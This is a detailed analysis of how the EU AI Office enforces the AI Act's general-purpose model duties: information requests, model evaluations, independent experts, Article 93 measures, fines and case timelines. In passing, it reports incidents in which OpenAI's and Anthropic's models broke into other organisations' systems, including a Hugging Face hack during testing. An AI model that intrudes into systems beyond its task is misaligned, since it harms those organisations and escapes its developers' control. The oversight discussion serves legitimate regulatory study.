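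These companies know first-hand whether a provider has given them the information Article 53 requires. They usually know much less about how the provider tested the model for dangerous abilities, so their complaints will probably concern missing documentation more often than poor safety testing.

Complainants have to give their names. The provider can read the file when it defends itself, and the Commission keeps complainants' personal data for ten years after closing the case, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. A start-up whose only product runs on one company's model therefore has good reason to hesitate before filing a complaint against that company.

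Other outsiders have no equivalent channel. Anyone can use the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* to complain about AI systems that the Office supervises, but the tool excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55. A newspaper that finds a provider's crawler ignoring robots.txt can still write to the Office, which may take up the matter on its own initiative.

Whistleblowers who work with a provider can report a breach anonymously through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. It includes a secure inbox, so officials can ask follow-up questions without learning who the person is. The tool launched at the end of November 2025 and is open to employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*).

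Legal protection against retaliation began only on 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). The protection comes from an EU directive, so an engineer in San Francisco probably can't rely on it and would have to stay anonymous. That may be difficult if only five people knew about the problem. But a single report could be very valuable, because an insider can tell the Office which document to ask for.

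Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must give reasons, describe the facts and name a contact at the provider.

At least a simple majority of the scientific panel's members must support an alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The panel has 60 members, so an alert needs at least 31 votes. Most members work in universities, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Scientific Panel*, so they may find it hard to agree on an alert quickly. If the panel needs more evidence, it can ask the Commission to request information from a provider. The Commission isn't obliged to send that request or to act on an alert.

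### Talks before a formal request

The Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider before using a formal power, but it is not required to. If it is considering testing the model, it can use the dialogue to learn about the provider's internal testing, safeguards and procedures for reducing systemic risks.

The Office also holds less formal technical compliance dialogues, which began during the year without sanctions. In a dialogue, an engineer can explain in an hour what might take weeks to establish from documents. But the provider decides what to show, and Articles 91 and 92 do not require it to answer questions there. If an answer is evasive, the Office can put the same question in a formal request.

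### What a request for information can cover

Under Article 91, in the current text published by the European Commission, the Commission can request the documentation that providers must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. For example, if a provider claims that only 12 employees can access its model weights, the Commission can ask for the access list and the records of who has accessed the weights.

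Each request must state:

- its legal basis and purpose;
- the information the Commission wants;
- the deadline;
- the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

The Act doesn't fix the length of the deadline for a reply. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed rules on evaluations and proceedings, requires the Commission to consider the circumstances when setting the deadline. A provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline expires. The provider must normally reply digitally, with a qualified electronic signature. A file that officials can't open counts as not received.

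The provider or its EU representative must supply the information, through people authorized to act for the company. Lawyers may reply for a client, but the client remains fully responsible for the answer. If a law firm passes on a false figure for the number of people with access to the weights, the Commission can fine the provider, as long as the provider was at least negligent.

A provider probably doesn't have to admit a breach. Since 1989 the EU's Court of Justice has held in competition cases that the Commission can demand facts and existing documents but can't force a company to admit an infringement that the Commission has to prove. The same reasoning would probably apply under the AI rules.

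Article 91 also covers only providers, so the Commission can't use it to make a cloud company confirm how much computing power a developer bought or an outside evaluator hand over notes. Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 lets officials search a company's offices. The Digital Omnibus did add inspection and sealing powers, which PPC Land links to the Office's new remit over AI systems.

### Can a provider ignore a "simple request"?

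On 24 August 2026 the Office sent its first formal requests, headed "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. The heading leaves some doubt about what happens if a provider doesn't reply.

In EU competition law, the Commission can fine a company for giving an incorrect or misleading reply to a simple request for information, but not for ignoring the request. To compel a reply, the Commission has to adopt a formal decision, and it can then fine a company that doesn't answer. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has the same two stages. Someone familiar with either law could easily conclude that an AI developer can safely ignore the first request and wait for a formal decision.

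Article 101(1)(b) of the AI Act, as reprinted by the European Commission, allows a fine when a provider intentionally or negligently fails to answer an Article 91 request. It doesn't mention a second request or a formal decision, so the Commission can start proceedings over an unanswered request as soon as the deadline has passed. The Commission must hear the provider before imposing a fine.

Press accounts are consistent with this. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* described the August letters as a demand for information and the first use of the Commission's enforcement powers. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) also called them a demand and reported that they went to dozens of companies. Before enforcement began, Christoph wrote that providers could be fined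 for not responding. He put the maximum fine for this at 1% of turnover, lower than for other breaches, but Article 101 sets the same ceiling for all the breaches it lists.

A provider has one argument for the competition-law reading. Article 91 requires the letter to mention fines for bad answers but not for silence, whereas a request for access to a model must mention fines for refusing access. A provider could argue that Parliament and the Council would have required a warning about silence too if they had meant to punish it.

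This argument is weak because Article 91 also states that the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 expressly covers failure to comply. The Commission may still prefer to send a reminder first, since any fine has to be proportionate. A provider that receives one of these letters should check its legal basis and, if the letter cites Article 91, should not treat it as optional, whatever its heading.

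### When the Office may test a model

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows tests for two purposes. The Office can test a model to check whether the provider is meeting its duties, but only if the information it got under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also test a model with systemic risk to investigate the model's EU-level risks, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel, and it doesn't have to request information first.

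In either case, the AI Office must consult the AI Board but doesn't need the Board's agreement. The Board met on 18 November and expects to meet again in early March, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Before an urgent test, the Office would presumably have to consult the members between meetings.

The Office's power to test a model before release is less clear. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), The New York Times described enforcement over July's Hugging Face hack as murky, because OpenAI's models carried it out during testing and the Act generally exempts testing before release. The Office would have a stronger case if the developer already relied on the model internally for a service it provides to others, because the Commission's guidelines can treat that use as placing the model on the market.

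Even for models that are clearly covered, signatories can send the Model Report on the day of release, so the Office will often run its first tests after people have started using the model.

### How much access evaluators get

Article 92 mentions access through an application programming interface (API), the connection that other companies' software uses to send requests to a model. It also allows "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Article 2 of the implementing regulation lists several kinds of access, which let evaluators do different things:

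| Access | What evaluators could do with it |
|---|---|
| API | Question the model as a customer's software would and see what it refuses |
| Internal access | Try versions and tools that customers never see |
| Source code | Examine how the safeguards and tests work |
| Model weights | Train the model further to see whether its safeguards come off |
| Hosting infrastructure | Check how the provider protects and monitors the model |
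| System state | Inspect and change what happens inside the system during a test |

The Commission can request every level of access that the provider's employees have, as well as other kinds of access. The access must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation.

Suppose the Office suspects that a provider has understated how much its model can help with cyberattacks. The model may refuse every dangerous request sent through the API. This is evidence that the safeguards work against those requests, but the model may still be able to help with attacks, which would matter if someone stole the weights or found a way around the safeguards. Evaluators could have a version that doesn't refuse attempt a series of attacks on a closed network, count how many succeed, and compare the result with the provider's Model Report.

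The Commission's decision must specify the technical means, conditions and deadline for access. It can also set minimum speeds and volumes. An evaluation may involve thousands of long tasks, so without these minimums a provider could formally grant access but make the connection so slow that the tests took months. The regulation also prohibits technical constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

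### Logs and the security of the model

The most disputed rule lets the Commission order a provider to disable any logging that could record the Commission's access, but only as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. If a provider could read the evaluators' questions, it could work out what the Office suspected, or train the next version to pass the same tests.

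CCIA Europe (2026), an association of technology companies, objected to this rule when the Commission consulted on a draft in April. It argued that providers need logs to detect intruders and that switching them off could conflict with the cybersecurity duty in Article 55 and with other laws. It suggested controlled test environments that would keep the evaluation confidential without disabling the logs.

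The association also wanted API access to be the normal method and deeper access a last resort. It called access at employee level a "dangerous precedent". The Commission accepted some of its requests in the final text:

| What CCIA Europe wanted | Final regulation |
|---|---|
| API access preferred, deeper access as a last resort | No order of preference, but access must suit the aims of the evaluation |
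| No access at employee level | Commission may request it |
| No orders to disable logs | Allowed as far as the evaluation requires |
| A way to object to an expert | Providers may submit reasoned observations |
| No direct appointment of panel members | Allowed |
| A say in how providers share real-time data | Commission may invite proposals |

The objection is serious for weights, because a company can't recall copied weights the way it can change a stolen password. If a dishonest evaluator copied them, or someone stole them through an evaluator's compromised laptop, the theft would be harder to detect and trace without logs.

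Evaluators could work on the provider's own machines, inside its existing security, because the regulation doesn't require anyone to copy the weights to Brussels. The Commission can order the provider to disable logging only if that logging could track the Commission's access. The Commission could also leave the logs running and have someone outside the provider's control hold them until the evaluation ends, but a provider would have to negotiate this because the regulation doesn't require it.

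Outside experts must also commit to keeping information confidential and maintaining security protocols. The Commission must assess those protocols before appointing an expert, but CCIA Europe had wanted them to be a strict condition of appointment.

### Who may do the testing

The Commission can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can choose them after an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement or directly from the scientific panel.

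Article 3 of the implementing regulation contains the independence test. The Commission must take account of:

- any ownership, governance, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a provider;
- earlier evaluations that the expert carried out for the Commission;
- contracts with the provider under evaluation, or with any other provider, over at least the 12 months before the evaluation.

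Experts must also declare their interests and stay independent throughout their appointment. The Commission must take a contract within the 12 months into account, but such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. The Commission may end an expert's appointment if a provider's objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the legal criteria.

These rules are stricter than the voluntary arrangements in the United States, where the developer agrees to who evaluates its models and on what terms. But the rules make it harder to find qualified evaluators. Christoph described the pool of outside evaluators able to assess frontier models as very small, and several of the best-known groups work with the developers.

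For example, if Apollo Research's four-month project at OpenAI ends in March 2027, the contract will count in any independence assessment until about March 2028, even if the Office wants Apollo to test a Google model. The scientific panel doesn't entirely solve the problem, because its members include Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo. The Commission could decide that a past contract with a rival does little harm, but the provider might then challenge the results. The Commission could avoid this dispute by using academics with no such ties, though they may have less experience testing the largest models.

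### Does the Office have enough people?

The AI Office had 145 staff in six teams at the end of July 2026, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Other counts are close. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave 36 for the evaluation unit, and *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (Politis) gave 71 for the two enforcement units together.

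If systemic-risk duties apply to 15 providers, the top of the Code drafters' estimate, a safety team of 38 would have two or three people per provider to read the frameworks and Model Reports, follow up incidents and organise tests. By comparison, Apollo alone has assigned six people to its project at OpenAI.

The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. If all of them went to these two teams, their total would rise from 72 to 110. Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain has called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Even 110 would be well short of that, and the Digital Omnibus has also given the Office more AI systems to supervise.

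Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French organisation that works on AI risk management, told Soares that the Office should concentrate its limited resources on the few providers with the most capable models. She also argued that it shouldn't wait for a major incident before acting. Concentrating on those few providers seems the best use of a small team, although most others would get little more than a check of their paperwork.

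The Office may find it harder to add expertise than staff. It has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who works on the safety, verification and control of AI systems, as its lead scientific adviser. His role includes model testing and evaluation. He can help the Office choose good methods, but it still needs engineers to build and run the tests.

### Checking compute and test results

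In November 2026, three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter asking EU leaders to ensure full enforcement of the rules for frontier AI. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk, they argue that the most demanding duties still rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about, for example, compute use and evaluation results. They also want the Commission to follow its requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

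The Office could check evaluation results by repeating some of the tests. It would need the same version of the model, similar tools and a similar number of attempts, because all of these can change a score. Suppose a provider reports that its model completed 12% of a set of cyberattacks, but the Office gets 35%. The provider may have misreported its result, or the Office may have found a better way to use the model. Test logs would help the Office tell which happened, and either explanation would be relevant to whether the provider had assessed the risk properly.

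Compute is harder to verify, because repeating a large training run would be far too expensive. The Office can make a rough check with a common formula for language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 5 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the threshold for presuming systemic risk. If the provider had declared 8 × 10²⁴, the Office would have a reason to ask for hardware records and training logs.

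But the provider also supplies the parameter and token counts, and it could understate these and the compute figure consistently. A cloud company's invoices would be better evidence, but the Commission can request them only from the provider. Google trains its models in its own data centres, so there may be no outside records to check its figures against. The Commission can still designate a model because of its capabilities, so a low compute figure doesn't by itself exempt a provider from the systemic-risk duties.

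## How the AI Office orders changes and sets fines

If the AI Office concludes from documents or tests that a provider is breaching its duties, the Commission can request changes under Article 93 of the AI Act, start proceedings for a fine under Article 101, or do both. The Act does not require the Commission to request changes before imposing a fine.

### The measures in Article 93

The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission make three kinds of request, where "necessary and appropriate". It may ask a provider to:

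- (a) take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright, the summary of training content and the EU representative;
- (b) reduce a systemic risk, if a test of the model under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about such a risk at EU level;
- (c) restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The Act calls these requests, but they are orders in practice because the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply.

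The Commission could use (a) to ask a provider without a copyright policy to write one. If testers found that a model could break into hospital networks, the Commission could use (b) to ask for stronger safeguards and (c) to keep the model off the EU market until those safeguards worked. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it by switching off access, but one that has published the weights can only stop offering them, because it can't delete other people's copies.

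The most drastic measure, in point (c), need only be necessary and appropriate, whereas point (b) requires a test with worrying results. A provider told to withdraw its main product would almost certainly argue that a milder measure would have been enough.

### The missing Article 55

Point (a) does not mention Article 55, which contains the duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission therefore can't use it to tell a provider to carry out better safety tests, protect its weights or report incidents. The omission may be deliberate, since (b) deals with systemic risk separately, but it leaves the Commission with less direct routes:

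- It can test the model and, if the results are serious enough, request mitigation under (b).
- It can request a restriction or withdrawal under (c).
- It can accept an offer from the provider to reduce the risk, and make that offer binding.
- It can fine the provider under Article 101, which covers any breach of the Act's "relevant provisions", including Article 55.

Article 53 requires providers to document their testing and its results, so the Commission can also use point (a) to demand that a provider fill gaps in its testing records, but not to demand new tests.

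The omission matters more for some duties than for others. If the Office suspects weak protection of model weights, its evaluators can examine the infrastructure that hosts the model, and a bad result could justify a request under (b). If a provider has failed to report a serious incident, testing the model will not reveal the failure. Withdrawing the model over one late report would usually be disproportionate, so the main way to enforce that duty is a fine or the threat of one.

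### How an offer becomes binding

During a structured dialogue, a provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to reduce a risk at EU level. The Commission can then make those commitments binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which a company can settle a case by changing its conduct without a finding that it broke the law.

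Only providers of models with systemic risk can use the procedure, and they can't use it to settle disputes about copyright or missing documentation.

The Commission has settled parts of cases under the Digital Services Act (DSA) in a similar way. At the end of November 2026 it accepted Meta's commitments to give Facebook and Instagram users easily accessible complaint systems (EUbusiness, *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content*, 2026). Three days later it accused Meta of failing to protect users from scam advertisements. An AI developer that settles one problem should not assume that the Office will drop the others.

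A binding commitment is much stronger than a promise to the White House, but the penalty for breaking one is unclear. Article 101 allows a fine for ignoring a measure "requested under Article 93", and a provider could argue that it offered its commitment without being asked. But the Commission can reopen the case and fine the provider for the underlying breach. Article 93 doesn't require the Commission to publish the commitments, so outsiders may be unable to check whether providers keep them.

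### The grounds for a fine

According to the text of Article 101 published by the European Commission, the Commission may fine a provider that has intentionally or negligently:

1. infringed the relevant provisions of the Act;
2. failed to answer a request for documents or information, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
3. failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
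4. failed to give the Commission access to a model for testing.

The condition of intent or negligence protects a provider that took reasonable care and still got something wrong. Suppose a company reports the wrong amount of training compute because its supplier's meter had a defect the company could not have noticed. The Commission can't fine the company but can require it to correct the documentation, because Article 93 doesn't depend on fault. If managers had ignored an engineer's warning about the meter, the error would probably count as negligent.

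### The ceiling

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher:

maximum fine = the larger of 0.03 × annual turnover and €15 million

The two limits meet at a turnover of €500 million, because 3% of that is exactly €15 million.

| Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as share of turnover |
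|---|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million | 7.5% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €40 billion | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion | 3% |

Because of the fixed limit of €15 million, a start-up with a turnover of €20 million could in theory be fined three quarters of its turnover. Under Article 99, which covers most other fines under the Act, the lower of the two limits applies to small and medium-sized companies. Article 101 has no such rule, so a small model provider has to rely on the general requirement that fines be proportionate.

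The maximum fine is the same for all four grounds. The lower maximum of 1% that Christoph reports for withholding information is not in Article 101. The mistake may come from Article 99, which sets a maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for companies that give misleading information to national authorities or to the bodies that certify AI systems.

If the maximum fine for withholding information were lower than for other breaches, a provider with a damaging test report might find it cheaper to hide the report than to hand it over. With a single maximum, the provider can't be sure of that. The fines for withholding the report and for any breach it reveals could still differ, because the Commission must consider how serious each breach was. The article leaves open whether the maximum applies to each breach separately or to all the breaches in one decision.

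It is also unclear whose turnover counts. Article 101 refers to the provider's turnover, and a provider may be one company in a large group. In competition cases, the Commission normally counts the whole group's turnover. Christoph does the same for Google's parent company, Alphabet, and calculates a maximum fine of more than €9 billion.

### "Preceding financial year" and a fast-growing company

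Article 101 doesn't specify which event the financial year has to precede. EU courts have generally read similar wording in competition law to mean the last full financial year before the Commission's decision, not before the breach. The choice of year makes a large difference for a company growing as fast as Anthropic.

Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17 billion in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 and $1.16 billion for the first half of 2025. The third quarter ended on 30 September, so the company's financial year appears to match the calendar year.

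If the Commission fined Anthropic in December 2026, the maximum fine would depend on the company's 2025 revenue. Anthropic's revenue was about $2.6 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Its fourth-quarter revenue was probably between the $1.4 billion of the third quarter and the $4.7 billion of the first quarter of 2026. Revenue for the year would then be between $4 billion and $7.3 billion, and the maximum fine between about $120 million and $220 million.

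From January 2027, the preceding year used to set the ceiling will be 2026. Anthropic earned $33.3 billion in the first nine months of that year, and if the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be $50.3 billion. The ceiling would then be about $1.5 billion, roughly seven to 13 times what it would have been for the same breach a few weeks earlier.

The maximum fine therefore rises during a long investigation if the company is growing and falls if it is shrinking. A company's latest quarterly results are also a poor guide to the maximum it could face today. But a higher maximum doesn't oblige the Commission to impose a larger fine, and a provider could object if its fine had grown only because the case was slow.

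### What brings a fine below the ceiling

When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, along with proportionality and appropriateness. It must also consider binding commitments under Article 93 and commitments in a code of practice, so following the Code of Practice may reduce a fine. The fine must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". Article 101 contains no formula for turning these factors into an amount.

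The article doesn't mention cooperation, earlier infringements or steps to repair the damage, but the Commission could consider them when deciding whether a fine is proportionate. A provider that discovers a mistake, reports it and corrects it the same week would have a good argument for a small fine or none, partly because the infringement was short.

DSA fines give some idea of how the Commission weighs such factors. When it fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million in May 2026, it considered how many EU users the infringement had affected and how long it had lasted, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). It called the failure to assess risks properly a particularly serious infringement. Two months later, it took the same view in its case against another marketplace, AliExpress, but gave the company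 credit because the law was new, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026). The first AI developers to face fines will probably ask for the same credit. The argument that the law is new will weaken over time, and it was never very strong for duties like publishing a summary, which providers have known about since 2024.

The AliExpress fine was also far below the maximum. Eunews (2026) put the turnover of AliExpress's parent company, Alibaba, at €120 billion. On that basis, the fine was just under 0.5% of turnover, while the DSA's 6% ceiling would have allowed €7.2 billion. The AI Act's 3% ceiling would allow €3.6 billion on the same turnover, more than six times the fine.

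### Interim measures

Regulation 2026/1755, which the European Commission adopted in July 2026, sets out the detailed procedure for fines. The Commission can request information, test models and request measures before it opens formal proceedings. In urgent cases it can also order interim measures before that point, including keeping a model off the market. To order interim measures, it needs a prima facie finding of an infringement (the evidence points to a breach at first sight) and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

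This is the most legally doubtful part of the regulation. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, argues in *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) that EU law allows such measures only against AI systems, not models. An implementing regulation can't give the Commission powers that the parent law doesn't, and Article 101 authorises the Commission only to set out "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards". The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to have a model withdrawn, so the regulation only lets it act faster. That is a reasonable reply, but Article 93 doesn't mention orders based on a provisional finding, and a court might side with the industry.

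CCIA Europe also complained that providers had no right to be heard before an interim order. The final regulation didn't add one, but the Act gives them some protection. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, model providers have the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. Before acting, an authority must normally give a company at least ten working days to comment. In an emergency it can act at once, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and review the measure promptly.

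The regulation sets no time limit for interim measures, and Article 101 does not list ignoring an interim measure as a ground for a fine. If a provider ignored one, the Commission could request the same restriction under Article 93 and fine the provider for not complying with that request.

### From preliminary findings to a decision

After opening proceedings, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings before it can impose a fine. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply in writing. It can ask for an extension, but the Commission may ignore late replies.

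The reply can be no longer than 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each. That is roughly 40,000 words, enough for a detailed legal argument. Annexes that contain only evidence don't count towards the limit, so a provider can attach long test logs but can't use annexes to extend its argument.

The March 2026 draft set the minimum at only 14 days, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). CCIA Europe asked for at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases. It also asked that the Commission be able to waive the page limit. The Commission raised the minimum to 21 days and kept the page limit.

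A provider can't see the Commission's file until it receives the preliminary findings, so its lawyers may have to read the evidence and write the reply in the same 21 days. If the Commission has spent a year testing a model, that is very little time to repeat the tests and look for errors. A fair procedure would often require an extension, which the Commission has the power to grant.

The provider receives every document mentioned in the preliminary findings, with confidential parts removed. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the other documents without redactions, but only if the Commission knows their names and they agree not to share the contents, even with their client. The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional cases, and it doesn't have to disclose its internal papers or those of the AI Board and the scientific panel.

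CCIA Europe complained that these rules allow too much disclosure. A developer under investigation wants to see all the evidence against it, but source code or trade secrets it has supplied may also end up in the file on a rival. If the Commission intends to disclose something a company considers confidential, the company has one week to object. CCIA Europe asked for extensions when many documents are in dispute, but the final text still gives one week.

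### Closing and reopening a case

If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings by decision. When the case began with a complaint from a company that builds on the model, that company can comment before the Commission closes it.

The Commission can reopen a closed case. The regulation gives several examples of when it may do so:

- the provider has broken its binding commitments, or the measures have not worked;
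- the Commission closed the case because of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information;
- the model's systemic risks at EU level have changed significantly.

These are only examples, so the Commission could reopen a case for other reasons. CCIA Europe warned that this would leave providers in "a permanent state of legal uncertainty" and proposed allowing cases to be reopened only for significant new evidence. But the power to reopen is useful when most of the evidence comes from the provider. If a company got its case closed with a false test report, the Commission should be able to reopen it after learning that the report was false. The industry's objection is stronger when the provider was honest and the Commission has merely changed its mind.

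### The limitation period

The Commission has five years to impose a fine. The period starts on the day of the conduct or, if the breach continued, on the day it ended. A request for information, a request for access to a model, an invitation to a structured dialogue or the opening of proceedings restarts the period, and other investigative steps can too.

If a provider publishes an overdue summary of its training content on 1 March 2027, the Commission can fine it for the delay until March 2032. If the Commission requests documents in June 2030, the deadline moves to June 2035. More requests could extend it further, but not beyond March 2037, ten years after the breach ended. Time that the Commission's decision spends before the EU courts doesn't count toward these limits. Once a decision on a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect the money. That period starts again if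 the Commission takes steps to enforce payment, changes the amount or refuses a request to change it.

CCIA Europe asked the Commission to make each step pause the period instead of restarting it, and to list every step that counts. The Commission accepted neither proposal, so providers have good reason to keep testing records for ten years, even for models they retired long ago.

### How long a case may take

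The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the best available guide to how quickly the Commission will enforce the general-purpose AI rules, because the Commission enforces the DSA against the largest platforms through a similar sequence of requests, preliminary findings and decisions. Those platforms' duties began in August 2023, and the Commission issued its first fine more than two years later.

The European Commission imposed that fine on the social network X, as Bellissens (2026) reported in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act* gives the opening date of the AliExpress case, and the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) covers the case against Meta over scam advertisements.

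| Company | Case opened | Preliminary findings | Fine | Time from opening to fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 18 December 2023 | Before the fine | €120 million, 5 December 2025 | Almost 24 months |
| AliExpress | 14 March 2024 | June 2025 | €550 million, 20 July 2026 | 28 months |
| Temu | 31 October 2024 | July 2025 | €200 million, 28 May 2026 | 19 months |
| Meta (scam advertisements) | April 2024 | 3 December 2026 | None yet | Still open after about 31 months |

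At the same pace, a case opened on 2 August 2026, the day the Commission's AI powers began, would lead to a fine between March and December 2028. Some AI cases should be quicker. If a provider doesn't answer a request, the Commission needs little more than the request and proof that no reply came. A case about whether a company tested its model properly would probably take as long as the DSA cases or longer, because the AI Office has few people who can judge such tests.

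In the Temu case, the Commission used independent product tests as well as Temu's risk assessments and its answers to two formal requests. An independent organisation bought products on the site and found that many of the chargers failed basic safety tests, which helped to show that Temu had seriously underestimated the risk. The Commission also criticised Temu for relying on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service. An AI developer that copied its risk assessment from published research, without testing its own model, could face the same criticism.

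Under the DSA, the Commission can also impose periodic penalty payments, which accumulate until the company complies. Article 101 of the AI Act mentions such payments in its rules for setting the amount of a penalty, but it only gives the Commission the power to impose fines. If a provider paid its fine and kept breaking the rules, the Commission would probably have to request a measure under Article 93 and then open a new case if the provider ignored the request.

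On the other hand, the AI Act makes it easier to remove a product than the Digital Services Act does. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) describes a very high threshold for banning a platform under that law, with a court involved as a safeguard. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can request the withdrawal of a model. For a developer with most of its revenue outside the EU, a fine of 3% of worldwide turnover could well cost more than losing the EU market for a few months, but withdrawal is the greater threat to a developer that depends on European customers.

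### Review by the Court of Justice

A provider normally has about two months to challenge the Commission's decision in the EU courts. The case starts in the General Court, the lower of the two courts that make up the Court of Justice of the European Union. The challenge doesn't automatically suspend the decision. Peers recounts that Amazon persuaded a judge to delay its DSA duty to publish information about its advertisers, but the higher court overturned the delay. A developer fighting the withdrawal of its model would have to ask for a similar suspension and might not get it.

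Article 101 gives the Court "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so the judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine set by the Commission. In an ordinary challenge, they can only annul a decision or let it stand. EU judges have rarely raised fines in competition cases, but a provider that appeals could still have to pay more.

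## What the AI Office has done since August 2026

Four months after gaining its powers over general-purpose AI models, the AI Office had used only its power to request information. By 6 December 2026 it had questioned more than 30 companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic had answered questions about incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. The Commission had not announced that it had tested a model, issued an order, opened formal proceedings or fined a provider.

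### The requests of 24 August

Two days after the first letters went out, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president in charge of technology, described them in an interview with Euractiv. The Office had asked some developers of the most advanced models about:

- how they protect their models and the buildings and machines that house them, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model;
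- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model once it is available to the public.

It had also asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with EU copyright rules.

The letters went beyond these topics. According to Mätzler, they show that the Office expects a provider to have determined by now whether it has a general-purpose model and whether that model carries systemic risk. It also expects the provider to have written its documentation, appointed an EU representative, and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler had found the Office very cooperative before August.

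Virkkunen didn't name the recipients in August. She said the Office had not written to every provider because it had been in very close dialogue with some in recent months. A company may have received no safety questions because the Office thought it knew enough from their talks, so the lack of questions doesn't show that the company passed an inspection.

Choosing recipients this way may leave the companies that talk to the Office most with the least legal risk for what they say, because a misleading remark in an informal meeting is harder to punish than a misleading answer to a formal request.

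In October Virkkunen told European news agencies that OpenAI and Anthropic had received binding requests. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that she said several Chinese companies had received them too. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code of Practice, so signatories can still receive such requests. A request may be the Office's first chance to see any safety documents from a Chinese developer that has not signed.

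Euractiv reported that the Commission would send a second request before fining a company for silence, although Article 101 doesn't require one.

### The missing summaries of training data

Virkkunen said the Office had sent the copyright requests to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data, or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. A company that received one had therefore probably left something undone, whereas a company that received the safety questions might have been chosen only for its size and importance.

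The summary must be public, so outsiders can easily check whether it exists. Euractiv reported that many developers had published only sketchy information or none. In the AI Office's template, providers list the main data sets used to train a model and the web domains that supplied most of the material they collected online. They also state whether they used licensed works, data from their own users or text generated by other AI models. A statement that a model was trained on "publicly available data" gives far less detail than this.

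Rightholders need the list of domains because EU copyright law lets them opt out of some AI training. The law firm Curtis (2026) explains that a 2019 directive allows companies to copy protected works for text and data mining, which covers much AI training. But rightholders can opt out of commercial uses. A newspaper that has opted out and finds its domain in the summary has a reason to ask the provider when it collected the articles and whether it had noticed the opt-out. Without a summary, the newspaper may not know which provider to ask.

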